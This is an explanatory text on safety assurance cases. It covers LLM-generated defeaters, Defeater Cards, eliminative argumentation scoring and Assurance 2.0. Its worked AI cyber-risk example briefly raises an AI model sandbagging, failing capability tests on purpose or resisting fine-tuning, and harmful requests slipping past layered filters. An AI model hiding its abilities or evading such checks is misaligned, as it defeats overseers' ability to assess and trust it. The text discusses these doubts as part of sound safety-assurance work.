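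### Language models as a source of doubts

In 2023, *Supporting Assurance Case Development Using Generative AI* proposed using generative AI to help engineers develop assurance cases. Searching for defeaters looks like a fairly safe use of it, because a doubt the model makes up mostly wastes an engineer's time, whereas made-up evidence can make an unsafe system look safe.

The early tests were weak. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases*, Khakzad Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues (2024) asked the model 22 questions about a notation for defeaters. Two experts graded the answers from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (incorrect), and the average grade was 1.40. But Graydon and Lehman object to such quizzes because the answers are in online manuals, and knowing a notation is different from finding a flaw.

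CoDefeater is a 2024 process for finding defeaters with language models. In initial trials on two systems, the models found known defeaters and some plausible ones that nobody had foreseen. Graydon and Lehman describe a test in which a model looked for defeaters to 58 statements about the Large Hadron Collider, and human assessors compared its answers with an existing list. The model fully identified more than half of the defeaters on the list. However, the examples in such tests came from papers published before the models' training data ended, so the models may have been reproducing their training data. Matching a human list is also weak evidence that a model can find defeaters that people miss.

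Viger, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, used AI to generate 171 defeaters for two industrial cases, the collider's protection system and a car's adaptive cruise control. The arguments' developers confirmed 25% as reasonable doubts or real errors. Viger (2025), in a talk with the same title, reported a study of eight practitioners, who adopted about 32% of the generated defeaters. About 23% of the defeaters in that study came only from the humans and about 30% only from the model. Roughly 5% of the generated defeaters were beyond repair, for example because they were incoherent.

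These results suggest that a model is useful for a second search for defeaters, and the practitioners liked it best as a check after their own first pass. The results don't show that the finished cases were better than cases written with a good checklist, a comparison that Graydon and Lehman ask for. False doubts may also do some harm, because someone who has rejected two suggestions out of three may read the next one carelessly. Graydon and Lehman worry more generally that automation will tempt people to skip the thinking.

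It is also hard to say which defeaters are good. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, examined how two human reviewers had scored the 2024 set. The reviewers gave each defeater 0, 1 or 2 for stating what was wrong, where in the case it was, and why it mattered. Rohlinger and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa (named after a different Cohen), which compares the observed agreement pₒ with the agreement pₑ that chance alone would produce:

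κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. When scoring why a doubt about the cruise control mattered, the reviewers agreed on 42 of 75 defeaters, or 56%. They would have agreed on about 57% by chance, so kappa was −0.02. The highest kappa for any part of either case was 0.44. Kappa can seem too low when most scores are the same, as they were here, but 56% agreement is poor regardless.

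Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a program to do the scoring, and it achieved an average F1 score of 0.84 (F1 is a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1). However, the program learned from defeaters on which the two reviewers had agreed, so it can reproduce their shared idea of a well-written doubt but may not recognise whether a doubt is true.

All these success rates come from models from 2024 or earlier, and current models would probably do much better. The disagreement between human reviewers will be harder to reduce. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) explores also using language models to review assurance cases. If one model proposes the doubts and a similar model judges them, both may well miss the same problems.

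### Defeater Cards and padded lists

A list of defeaters is of limited use to a reviewer who cannot tell where each one came from or why the developer dismissed it. In June 2026, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, proposed a standard form to fill in for each defeater. The top of the card has an identifier, tag, type, version, date and status, such as open or mitigated. The rest follows six questions:

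| Question | What goes on the card |
|---|---|
| What? | The affected claim or evidence, the doubt and its source |
| Why? | The rationale, underlying assumptions and severity |
| Who? | The people or tools involved, and their expertise |
| When? | The trigger, frequency and stage of the system's life |
| Where? | The component and operating conditions |
| How? | Monitoring and mitigation, how reliable they are, and the remaining risks |

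In one example, a drone combines radar, a camera and radio signals to avoid other aircraft. The argument assumes that several sensors are more reliable than one. According to the card, radar clutter or a partly hidden object can make the sensors disagree, so the drone alternates between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it. The proposed remedy, keeping the camera from pointing too close to the sun, addresses glare but not radar clutter. A reader can see this mismatch because the cause and the remedy are on the same page. The card lists the defeater as open.

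Gohar and colleagues derived 16 criteria for good documentation from 46 papers and their own experience. They offer less evidence that the cards work. They present two worked examples, the drone and a circuit made of DNA, and have published twelve more cards covering seven systems. They have not yet run a user study, so nobody knows whether people who fill in cards find more defeaters or judge them better.

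They also warn about "confidence-inflating" defeaters and what they call defeater hacking, which means choosing, omitting or misclassifying defeaters to make a case look robust. A developer could do this simply by listing twenty trivial doubts, such as the possibility that the test computer lost power, refuting them all, and reporting that only one of twenty-one doubts remains, even though that one might be sandbagging. Refuting trivial doubts barely changes the probability of the claim. If the claim starts at 0.7 and a trivial doubt at 0.001, refuting the doubt raises the claim to about 0.7007. But readers who look at the length of the list may be misled.

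Very vague defeaters cause a similar problem. Gohar and colleagues found several in the literature that amounted to "Unless it doesn't work." A card makes padding and vagueness easier to spot because it must include a rationale and a severity. But the developer fills in the card, and a developer who pads the list can also exaggerate the severity of its entries. Gohar and colleagues accept that the risk remains, and suggest outside assessment and drawing defeaters from logs and records of past failures.

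### Whether a search was thorough

A full record of the search, including who took part and what methods they used, lets a reviewer spot obvious gaps. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) sorts defeaters from published cases into categories, and any category in which the search found none is worth checking again. Even an extensive search can still miss defeaters, so it is better to estimate how many it missed.

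In the collider study, the engineers spent about 92 working days on the case and listed 105 defeaters, which three senior CERN experts then reviewed. By the study's count, the engineers had correctly identified 102 of 108 relevant defeaters, or 94%. Of the six they missed, they had dismissed two as irrelevant and written three as ordinary claims. The experts added the sixth, which was entirely new.

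This result is encouraging but has limits. The experts saw the finished argument before they commented, which may have steered them towards what was already there. The 108 also leaves out anything that both groups overlooked. The system was mature and well documented, so Viger and colleagues expect lower figures for newer systems, which include frontier AI models.

Two separate searches would give better information about how many defeaters remain unfound. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times, and the same method works for defeaters. Suppose one team finds 30 defeaters, another finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The second team found 18 of the first team's 30, or 60%. If it found 60% of all the defeaters, there are 24 / 0.6 = 40 in total. The teams have found 36 between them, so about four are missing. This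 assumes that the searches are independent and that all defeaters are equally easy to find. If both teams find the obvious ones and miss the obscure ones, the overlap is large and the estimate is too low.

Another check is to plant known flaws in a copy of the case and count how many the challengers find. This measures only how well they find the kinds of flaw that someone thought to plant.

None of these checks can prove that a list is complete. The keypad example includes this doubt: "Unless not all design errors relevant to keypad use have been identified". A developer can answer it by describing a long and careful search, but that answer relies on a new rule that if such a search finds nothing more, there is nothing more to find. That rule has exceptions too, and showing that none applies would take another search. The developer can still reduce the doubt, and figures such as the overlap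 between two independent teams' findings give a reviewer some idea of how much remains.

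## Eliminative argumentation and the counting of eliminated doubts

Once engineers have a list of doubts, they need to connect each one to the argument and track which they have answered. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein developed eliminative argumentation for this purpose between 2012 and 2015. Engineers draw a tree, called a confidence map, that contains the claims and evidence of an ordinary assurance case and the doubts about them. A case with no place for doubts can easily become a formality. Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation*, give the example of the Nimrod, a military aircraft that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. The fleet had flown for 30 years, and the inquiry found that everyone who worked on its safety case had assumed it was "safe anyway".

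Goodenough and colleagues explain their method with a medical device whose users type in settings on a keypad. The claim is that the designers have dealt with entry errors caused by the keypad's design. An ordinary case would support this with subclaims, one of which is that the key markings are unambiguous. On a confidence map, each subclaim is there to remove a doubt:

- Unless a user who tries to push one key pushes two.
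- Unless different users interpret the markings differently.
- Unless a single push registers as two, which engineers call key "bounce".

The map also includes the inference rule, which an ordinary diagram leaves out. Here, the rule is that if the designers have dealt with every design error they identified, they have dealt with the entry errors the design causes. The rule can fail if they overlooked an error, so the map lists that possibility as a doubt about the rule.

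Goodenough and colleagues prefer to list doubts before deciding how to answer them, because the doubts determine what evidence engineers need. In their view, a successful test matters only when someone can name a doubt that it removes.

### How the keypad markings reach 4|6

The map then develops the claim "keypad markings are unambiguous". This claim could be challenged if experts reviewing the design found an ambiguity, or if users made mistakes because they misread a key. The engineers respond with a design review that found no ambiguities and logs from trials that show no user errors. But each response is open to further doubts, either about the evidence (marked "But") or about the rule that leads from the evidence to the claim (marked "Unless").

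| Evidence | Doubt | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Review found no ambiguities | But the reviewed design is not the current one | Eliminated |
| Review found no ambiguities | Unless the review process was deficient | Eliminated |
| Logs show no user errors | But the logs are inaccurate | Eliminated |
| Logs show no user errors | Unless there were too few trials to expose every ambiguity | Eliminated |
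| Logs show no user errors | Unless the users were atypical | Remains |
| Logs show no user errors | Unless the conditions of use were atypical | Remains |

This part of the map has eight doubts, but only those at or nearest the ends of the branches count. That leaves the six specific doubts, which have replaced the two general ones about what a review or the users might reveal. The engineers have eliminated four of the six, so the claim has a score of 4|6, which Goodenough and colleagues read as "four out of six".

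Both remaining doubts are about whether the trials resembled real use. Perhaps all the test users were nurses who knew the manufacturer's previous model and already understood an odd symbol on one of the keys. Perhaps they worked in a bright, quiet room, while real users will often be tired and in poor light.

The engineers stop developing a branch when they judge that no further doubt about it is credible. The fullest account of the method, a 2015 report by the same three engineers that Graydon describes, uses two marks for this. "OK" means that an inference rule is true by definition and so has no exceptions. "Assumed OK" means that "positing a new doubt seems unproductive", a judgement that a reviewer can challenge. None of the keypad answers is true by definition, so each of the four eliminated doubts depends on someone's decision to stop there.

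Goodenough and colleagues insist that a score like 4|6 is not a fraction. Reducing it to 2|3 would suggest that one doubt remains instead of two. As with Cohen's grades, a score of zero would not mean that the claim is false.

When several claims support a larger one, the engineers pool the doubts and count any shared doubt once. Suppose one subclaim scores 2|3, another scores 3|4, and the step that joins them has one open doubt of its own. If the subclaims share no doubts, the larger claim gets 5|8. If all three doubts about the first subclaim also apply to the second, the larger claim gets 3|5.

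### 4,603 tests without a failure

In another example from the 2015 report, the claim is that a system is acceptably reliable, meaning that it fails on fewer than one demand in a thousand, with 99% statistical confidence. The evidence is that the system passed 4,603 consecutive tests chosen at random from the situations it will meet in operation.

To see where that number comes from, suppose the system does fail once in a thousand demands. It then passes any one random test with probability 0.999, and passes n independent tests in a row with probability 0.999ⁿ. The engineers want enough tests to make this probability 1% or less:

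0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.01

n ≥ ln(0.01) / ln(0.999) ≈ 4,602.9

The smallest sufficient whole number is 4,603. A system with a higher failure rate would be even less likely to pass them all.

The 99% is not the probability that the claim is true, because that probability also depends on what the engineers knew beforehand. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, point out that nobody tests a system without other information about it. Suppose the engineers are sure that the system either never fails or has a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing on each demand. If they first think the two equally likely, 4,603 clean tests raise the probability that it never fails to 0.99. If they have reason to be suspicious and start with a probability of 0.1, the same tests raise it only to about 0.92.

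Now suppose the engineers have run only 4,100 of the tests, all without a failure. If the failure rate were one in a thousand, the chance of this result would be 0.999⁴¹⁰⁰, or about 1.7%, so the statistical confidence is already 98.3%. To keep it at 99%, the engineers would have to weaken the claim slightly, to a failure rate below 0.00112.

The count gives a very different impression. If the map has a single doubt, "unless at least one failure occurs in 4,603 tests", then 4,100 tests have not eliminated it and the score is 0|1. The 2015 map instead splits this doubt in two, one for a sequence of 4,100 tests and one for 503 additional tests. After 4,100 tests the score is then 1|2. But a team that had run only the smaller batch would also have eliminated one doubt of two:

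| Tests without a failure | Confidence that the failure rate is below 0.001 | Doubts eliminated |
|---|---|---|
| 503 | 40% | 1 of 2 |
| 4,100 | 98.3% | 1 of 2 |
| 4,603 | 99% | 2 of 2 |
| 9,206 | 99.99% | 2 of 2 |

The last row resembles a claim in the 2012 report by Goodenough and colleagues that if 15,000 successful tests have eliminated a doubt, 30,000 would not increase confidence any further. This makes sense for deciding when a job is finished, because the engineers set a target and met it, but it leaves out most of the statistical information about how strong the evidence is.

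The confidence map is more useful for doubts that the statistics leave out. The calculation assumes that the engineers drew the tests at random from operational use and would have recognised a failure. If either assumption is wrong, the 99% figure is wrong too, and nothing in the formula would show it. The map records each assumption as a doubt that somebody has to answer.

The reliability map has a second argument, from the absence of errors in the program. The 2015 report uses the rule "if no errors exist, then the system is acceptably reliable", which it marks as true by definition. In slides from the same year, Goodenough draws the same conclusion from a weaker premise, that there are no coding errors that an analysis tool can detect. This rule has exceptions, because such tools can miss timing errors, mistakes in the specification and confusing user interfaces. The 2015 report states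 the same problem elsewhere as the doubt "unless other kinds of errors exist". Engineers can therefore remove a rule's exceptions by strengthening its premise, but they then have to prove the stronger premise.

### Graydon's objection to the count

Cohen's grade was a position on an ordered list of tests, each including the ones before it. Graydon objects that eliminative argumentation keeps Cohen's notation and the name "Baconian probability" but drops the order, and that without the order a higher score may not mean better support.

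Graydon's example is a claim that some software meets a safety requirement, supported by test results. One doubt is that the testers tested the wrong version of the software, and the other is that random bit flips in the computer's memory corrupted the test report while somebody was typing it. The second is possible but extremely unlikely to matter. An engineer who has resolved only one of these doubts scores 1|2, whichever one it is. If the more serious doubt were listed first, as Cohen recommended, an engineer who had resolved only the bit-flip doubt would score 0|2, while one who had resolved only the wrong-version doubt would still score 1|2.

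Goodenough and colleagues acknowledged that doubts are unlikely to be equally important, and that eliminating the more important of two doubts should give more confidence. But they did not think the score had to reflect this. They argued that a developer would not add extremely unlikely hazards with little impact to a safety case just to take credit for removing them, and would likewise leave out trivial doubts.

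This relies on developers being sensible as well as honest, and Graydon replies that even then the scores can differ. The example comes from Goodenough and colleagues' own 2012 report. A small program has four blocks of instructions, and the claim is that none contains an "egregious" error, meaning one that shows up every time the block runs. The engineers run one test, which goes through blocks 1, 2 and 4 without trouble. If they list one doubt per block, the score is 3|4. But the program has only two paths, and if they list one doubt per path, the same test gives 1|2. In both cases, the engineers know the same thing about the program, which is that they have not tested block 3.

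The 2012 report also uses this program to compare the count with a probability. Suppose each block has a one in a thousand chance of containing an egregious error. The probability that the program has none is then 0.999⁴, or 0.996, before any testing, and 0.999 after the test. Goodenough and colleagues find this increase unimpressive and think the move from 0|4 to 3|4 better explains why the test should make people more confident. The count does show how much of the program the test covered. But the probability rose so little because an error was already very unlikely, and someone deciding whether to use the program would want to know that.

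Their main reply to the objection is that readers should look at the doubts that remain. Whether the score is 3|4 or 1|2, one doubt is left, and it represents the work still to do. This is why they called the second number in the score "not so interesting".

The reply works for the four-block program, but the number of remaining doubts can also depend on the wording. An engineer could combine the two doubts left over from the keypad trials into "unless the trials were unrepresentative" and report one. Another could divide "the users were atypical" into separate doubts about their age, eyesight and training, and report four. The reply is convincing if it means that people should read the remaining doubts and ask how serious they are, but then the score adds very little to the list.

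Counting eliminated doubts can also do some harm when other people build on it. Graydon describes a proposal by Duan and colleagues to turn the counts into a beta distribution, a curve that can represent uncertainty about a proportion. The numbers of eliminated and remaining doubts become the curve's two parameters. Scores of 4|5 and 8|10 both produce a curve with an average of 0.8, but the second curve is narrower, which suggests greater certainty. Engineers could get from the first score to the second without running any new tests, by splitting each of their five doubts in two.

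Graydon accepted that the count could still be a fair guide if most of the doubts that engineers bother to write down are similar enough in importance. That assumption would need empirical support, and in 2016 Graydon knew of none. Graydon therefore recommended giving the count a new name, to avoid confusion with Cohen's ranks, and telling readers plainly that nobody had validated it.

The rest of the method does not depend on the count. The software company BlackBerry QNX used eliminative induction in the assurance case for the 2018 certification of its operating system. The company had written six earlier cases for the product in Goal Structuring Notation, each accompanied by a probability model called a Bayesian belief network, and auditors had accepted them all. It describes the newer approach as "still not quantitative" but values it because people can doubt the structure of the argument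 as well as the evidence, and it thought the resulting case was more honest. A company's account of its own product is weak evidence that the method makes systems safer, but it does suggest that engineers can find the doubts useful without relying on the count.

### Confidence without a count

The separate confidence argument that Hawkins, Kelly, Knight and Graydon proposed in 2011 already offered a way to eliminate doubts without scoring them. They called the safety argument and the confidence argument together an "assured safety argument". In one example, the safety argument says that an insulin pump is safe enough for routine use because its makers have dealt with the risk of dangerously low blood sugar, the risk of an allergic reaction to the materials, and other credible hazards. A small mark on this step refers the reader to the part of the confidence argument that discusses it. There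 the developers have to defend three statements:

- There is credible support for the step.
- They have identified the gaps in their knowledge about it, which Hawkins and colleagues call assurance deficits.
- The gaps that remain are acceptable.

They can defend the last statement by arguing either that evidence against the step is unlikely enough to exist or that the gap would make little difference to the safety argument. To answer someone who doubted the list of the pump's hazards, for example, they could explain how the makers searched for hazards, or show that any hazard the makers missed would probably trigger an existing alarm.

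The two arguments are kept apart because mixing them tends to produce a long, rambling case that is hard to read. A large system has so many steps that developers may be able to write confidence arguments only for the riskiest ones. These arguments do not produce a number that a regulator could compare with a threshold. Graydon argues that Cohen's ranks cannot provide one either. A plain count of eliminated doubts does give a number, but its meaning depends on how the engineers divided up their doubts.

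Goodenough and Weinstock later worked with Diemert and another engineer from the Canadian firm Critical Systems Labs on a version of eliminative argumentation that expresses confidence in words (unknown, low, moderate or high). An assurance case describes what people know on a particular day, such as when the developer hands it to a regulator, but field data and further analyses may arrive later. They therefore include evidence that does not exist yet, mark it as unavailable, and write down in advance how much confidence each combination of evidence would justify.

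The simplest example is a routine that sorts a list. The doubt is that the routine has a defect, and three pieces of evidence could answer it: records of a code inspection, results of unit tests and a formal proof. The engineers write two rules. The first allows moderate confidence that there is no defect if they have the inspection and the tests, but not high confidence, because neither method can show that defects are absent. The second raises confidence if they also have the proof. The proof is currently missing, so confidence is moderate, and anyone reading the map can see that adding the proof would increase it.

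A longer example comes from a safety case for an air traffic system that Raytheon Canada supplied to Canada's air navigation service. Controllers give each aircraft a radar code. If two aircraft in the same airspace share a code, the system might show one aircraft's altitude as the other's. One doubt is that an arriving aircraft may be using a code already in use. The answer is that the system will detect the duplicate and someone will resolve it in time.

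The claim about detection rests on software tests, simulations and past field data, but the simulations might not cover enough situations. The engineers based them on real operations, which by itself gives low confidence in their coverage. An analysis showing that the simulations include the known hazardous scenarios would raise this confidence to high, but that analysis is not available. The low confidence passes up the map, so the engineers cannot say with high confidence that they have dealt with duplicate codes.

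Even with the missing analysis, two problems would remain. The simulation's models may not match the real system, and nobody has yet written the argument that people will resolve a duplicate in time. The map helps by showing that the analysis is worth having but will not be enough.

Diemert and colleagues also allow subclaims to support a claim directly, which the original method did not. They say that engineers "resolve" a doubt when they reduce it to an acceptable level, since eliminating it completely is often impossible. The pattern leaves engineers to decide how much doubt they can tolerate beneath a rule before its stated level of confidence no longer holds. Diemert and colleagues said that research on a formal way to combine different levels of confidence was ongoing.

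New evidence can also lower confidence. Suppose hospitals start using the medical device and one hospital reports that two nurses misread the same key. Goodenough describes several ways to record such a report if the developer does not fix the device, narrow the claim or show that the report is wrong. The engineers can add a new doubt to the map, "uneliminate" an old one (perhaps the doubt that there were too few trials), or leave the map as it is if the report fits a doubt that was still open. The last option might apply if, for instance, the two nurses were the first users who had not seen the manufacturer's previous model.

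*Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Diemert, 2026) extends this with Certus, a method and programming language. Engineers state their belief in ordinary phrases, such as very high belief that a claim is true, and write rules for how belief passes through the argument. A rule can depend on whether evidence is available or on a measurement from the running system, so the result can change during operation. Diemert developed Certus partly because existing quantitative methods could not account for defeaters. The evaluation consists of several technical analyses and one case study, so it is too early to say whether people make better decisions with Certus.

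### Whether refuting a doubt raises confidence

As in the sandbagging example, refuting a doubt raises the confidence of a reader who had allowed for it and only restores the confidence of one who had not. Suppose one reader believes that the keypad markings are unambiguous with probability 0.80. The other 0.20 is doubt, and 0.05 of it comes from the possibility that the users made mistakes which the logs failed to record. When the developer rules this out, the reader's belief rises to

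0.80 / (1 − 0.05) = 0.80 / 0.95 ≈ 0.84

A second reader also starts at 0.80 but has never thought about faulty logs. This reader's belief falls to 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76 when a critic mentions them, and returns to 0.80 when the developer rules them out.

The number of remaining doubts moves in the opposite direction to belief for both readers. For the first reader, faulty logs are already on the list, so refuting them might turn 4|6 into 5|6, which reduces the remaining doubts from two to one. For the second reader, naming the doubt turns 4|6 into 4|7 and refuting it gives 5|7, so the remaining doubts go from two to three and back to two. The number of eliminated doubts rises from four to five for both, even though the second reader's belief only returns to where it started. This is a good reason to follow the advice to look at what remains, although the number of remaining doubts doesn't measure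 how much belief changes.

A more careful reader might reserve some of the 0.20 for unlisted doubts. When the critic mentions faulty logs, this reader can move 0.05 from the unlisted doubts to the new one. Belief in the claim stays at 0.80, then rises to 0.84 when the new doubt is refuted. But if the critic found the omission within ten minutes, the reader should probably suspect that the list has other gaps and reserve more for them, which would lower belief in the claim.

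The calculation also assumes that if the doubt is true, the claim is false. That is right for a counterexample, and for the possibility that unrecorded mistakes really happened. It is often wrong for doubts about an inference. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the trial users were atypical, and that the markings would have an even chance of being unambiguous if they were. This doubt also accounts for 0.05 of the 0.20. But ruling it out removes the cases in which the users were atypical and the markings were fine anyway, so belief rises only to

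(0.80 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.10) = 0.75 / 0.90 ≈ 0.83

If the claim were equally probable with typical and atypical users, ruling out atypical users would leave belief in the claim at 0.80, although the map would show one more eliminated doubt.

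## Assurance 2.0 and the standard of indefeasibility

In eliminative argumentation, engineers build a case out of doubts and the reasons for dismissing them. In *Assurance 2.0*, Robin Bloomfield, of City St George's, University of London, and Rushby (2020) instead ask engineers to write a positive argument that the system is safe, with no logical gaps, and then search for doubts that could defeat it. Any remaining doubts must be small enough to accept openly. The rules are strict, but Bloomfield and Rushby think they make cases simpler, because writers have fewer choices to make and reviewers can see what each step has to achieve.

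### An argument without gaps

In many assurance cases, the subclaims only make the parent claim likely. In Assurance 2.0, the subclaims should guarantee the parent claim if they are true. This approach is called natural language deductivism, and it treats an argument in ordinary language as an attempt at a logical proof. Unlike in mathematics, the premises are "reasonable or plausible" rather than certain, so the conclusion is only reasonable or plausible too. The philosopher Trudy Govier introduced the name as a criticism, because everyday arguments rarely work like this. Bloomfield and Rushby adopted it anyway because they think an assurance case should meet a higher standard than an everyday argument.

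The case for deductive steps in Assurance 2.0 is that when subclaims merely suggest a conclusion, either the step is wrong or something is missing that nobody has identified. Suppose a developer argues that a model probably can't help attackers because it failed fifty hacking tasks. The model may have had poor tools or been sandbagging, or the tasks may have been badly chosen, and the word "probably" doesn't distinguish between these possibilities. To make the step deductive, the developer has to state the conditions under which the failures would establish that the model can't help attackers, and then defend the claim that those conditions hold.

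Such a condition is a sideclaim. The logical form of a step is

(sideclaim AND subclaims) → parent claim

Logically, a sideclaim is just another subclaim, but Bloomfield and Rushby keep it separate because its purpose is to show that the other subclaims are enough to establish the parent claim.

Engineers assemble the argument from a few standard kinds of step, called blocks. There were five originally and six by December 2025. The original five are:

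- Concretion replaces a vague claim with a precise one.
- Decomposition splits a claim into parts, such as components, hazards or periods of time.
- Substitution replaces a claim with another that guarantees it, usually on the basis of some scientific or engineering theory.
- Calculation works out a value in the parent claim from values in the subclaims.
- Evidence incorporation connects a claim to the evidence for it.

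Here is one branch of an assurance case for an AI model that a company wants to offer to customers. The top claim is that the model is safe to offer with respect to cyber risk, and each row below it replaces or divides the claim above.

| Block | New claim or evidence | Sideclaim |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Over the next year, the model will give no customer real help with a cyberattack | Helping customers to attack is the only way the model could add cyber risk |
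| Decomposition | It will give no real help with (A) conventional attacks or (B) novel ones | Every attack is conventional, novel or a mixture, and help with a mixture would include help with A or B |
| Substitution, for A | The model cannot do any of fifty chosen tasks | Real help with a conventional attack requires the ability to do at least one of these tasks |
| Substitution | The model failed all fifty tasks, even after training on worked solutions to similar ones | A model with the ability to do a task would have succeeded after this training |
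| Evidence incorporation | The test report | The report is accurate and is about the model that the company will offer |

The first sideclaim is false as it stands, because a model could also expose its user's passwords by accident, so the developer has to widen the precise claim to cover accidents. In a looser argument the sideclaim would be an unstated assumption, but here it appears in the diagram.

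Branch B needs its own argument, which could include a calculation block. Suppose the company relies on a filter that misses one harmful request in 20, followed by a second check that misses one in 50. The sideclaim is that the second check works equally well on the requests that the filter missed. If that is true, only one harmful request in 1,000 gets through both. If the same disguises get past both checks, the figure could be as high as one in 50. The claims higher up would also have to allow for a small rate of failure instead of none.

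The last two rows of the table separate what the testers measured from what the developer wants to conclude. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the difference with American warplanes in the Second World War. Planes returning from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that planes hit in the engines were not coming back, so he advised adding armour to the engines, even though the returning planes had fewer holes there. Similarly, "the model failed the tasks" is a measurement, and concluding that the model cannot do the tasks needs further support. Bloomfield and Rushby judge that support with confirmation measures, which assess how strongly the evidence favours a claim.

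Bloomfield and Rushby call an argument valid if its pieces fit together and every branch ends in evidence, an assumption or an openly accepted doubt. Clarissa, a software tool they developed with Honeywell and other partners, can check this. The argument is sound only if people also judge that each step holds and that the evidence is strong enough. An absurd argument can pass the software check, so human reviewers have to do most of the assessment.

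Reviewers don't have to review everything from scratch. A separate document, which Bloomfield and Rushby call a theory, can explain why a certain kind of test supports a certain kind of conclusion. Specialists review it once, and many cases can then cite it. A theory of when fine-tuning reveals a model's hidden abilities would be very useful for the example above, but it would need a much longer record of successes and failures than AI developers have.

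### Stopped clocks and justified belief

Reviewers also need to know how sure they must be before they accept a step. Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, takes the answer from a debate about the nature of knowledge. Philosophers since Plato had traditionally treated knowledge as justified true belief. In 1963, Edmund Gettier described two cases in which someone has a justified true belief but doesn't seem to have knowledge. An older example from Bertrand Russell has the same pattern. Alice sees a clock that reads two o'clock and believes that is the time. It is, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her belief is justified, but it is true only by luck.

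Some philosophers responded by requiring a better justification. They call a justified belief indefeasible if it has no defeaters. A defeater is a further claim that would make the belief unjustified if the person came to believe it. Alice's belief has a defeater, namely that the clock has stopped.

Requiring that a belief have no defeaters is too strict. Suppose you see Tom Grabit steal a library book. Unknown to you, his mother says that he is away and that his identical twin was in the library. Her statement is a defeater for your belief that Tom stole the book, even though she has dementia and there is no twin. Philosophers therefore changed the requirement to having no *undefeated* defeaters, but this seems to invite an endless regress of defeaters for defeaters, and Rushby departs from the philosophers at this point.

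Rushby keeps indefeasibility but applies it only to the justification. Only an omniscient reviewer could check separately whether an assurance case's top claim is true. Engineers also have no use for beliefs that are badly justified and happen to be true. Suppose a faulty scoring program marks every answer wrong, and the model is in fact unable to do the tasks. The developer's claim is true by luck, as Alice's was, and the same program would have made a dangerous model look safe. A case meets Rushby's standard when its reviewers cannot imagine any new information that would change their decision, though the case could still turn out to be wrong.

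Rushby argues that a test can meet this standard even though testers could always run more tests, because there are two kinds of defeat. In "graduated" defeat, the evidence is of the right kind but limited in amount, as when testers use fifty tasks instead of five hundred. In "noetic" defeat, something wrong or missing removes the basis for the evidence, such as a faulty scoring program. Developers have to eliminate noetic defeaters, but they only have to keep graduated ones within limits. Sandbagging would be noetic, because a model that fails tasks on purpose can do so however many tasks testers use.

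### How one doubt reaches the top claim

Once the positive argument is in place, the developers and their reviewers try to break it. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) gives every claim one of three statuses: true, false or unsupported. "True" here means that the argument, as it stands, supports the claim. A parent claim is true if its sideclaim and all its subclaims are true, and is normally unsupported otherwise.

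Suppose a reviewer suspects that the model in the example resisted the training on worked solutions. The reviewer attaches this defeater to the sideclaim about training, which becomes unsupported even before anyone investigates. The claim that the model cannot do the tasks then becomes unsupported, followed by claim A, the precise claim about customers, and finally the top claim. No argument for B, however good, can prevent this. In eliminative argumentation, the same doubt might only change a score from 5|6 to 5|7.

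If the investigation refutes the defeater, the argument regains its earlier status. The developers can keep the defeater in the file as a comment, because later reviewers may have the same worry. If the investigation confirms the defeater, the sideclaim stays unsupported, and the developers have to change the argument or the system. The sideclaim may still be true, because a defeater can call a claim into question without proving it false.

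Contrary evidence can show that one claim is false while leaving another merely unsupported. If the model completes three of the fifty tasks, the claim that it cannot do any of them is false. Claim A, that the model gives no real help with conventional attacks, loses its support but could still be true. The argument relies on the premise that a model which cannot do the tasks cannot help, and it doesn't follow that a model which can do some of them does help. For example, all three tasks may have published solutions that any attacker could copy.

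The defeater about training is exploratory, meaning it raises a concern about some part of the argument. An exact defeater is the direct negation of the claim it points to, so the claim is false if the defeater is true and true if the defeater is false. If the defeater is unsupported, the claim is too. The software does not interpret the wording of claims, so the user has to mark a defeater as exact.

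Bloomfield and colleagues illustrate exploratory and exact defeaters with a case for a newly installed electric light. The positive argument is that the bulb, the switch and the wiring are all OK, with a sideclaim that nothing else needs checking. An exploratory defeater challenges the sideclaim, because any of the three might work now and fail soon. An engineer answers the worry that the bulb will wear out with an exact defeater, "the bulb has a long life", and supports it with evidence that the bulb is an LED. The exact defeater is true, so the worry about the bulb is false. But nobody has investigated the switch or the wiring, so the exploratory defeater, the sideclaim and the top claim are all still unsupported. The engineers have learned that "OK" was too vague, and they should rewrite the case to say how long the light will keep working.

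### Doubts that a developer may accept

Some doubts will remain however long the developers work. A system may be able to withstand the failure of one sensor, and past experience may suggest that this is enough, but two could always fail. Bloomfield and Rushby allow developers to accept such a doubt if its risk is below a set threshold. The risk combines the chance that they are wrong to dismiss the doubt with the worst consequences if they are. There are four categories:

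- Significant: this doubt alone exceeds the threshold, so the developers must eliminate it or reduce its risk.
- Minor: this doubt alone is below the threshold, but many like it could exceed it.
- Manageable: a group of minor doubts is few enough, and mild enough in total, to stay below the threshold.
- Negligible: even many doubts of this kind stay below the threshold.

Only manageable and negligible doubts may remain in a finished case. Suppose the threshold is a yearly chance of one in 1,000 of a serious incident, and each minor doubt adds at most one in 50,000. Ten such doubts add at most one in 5,000, which is within the threshold, but a hundred could add one in 500, which is twice the threshold.

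In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) say that if reviewers suspect a step's subclaims do not establish its parent claim, the developers must investigate and eliminate that doubt. They cannot accept it as a residual doubt.

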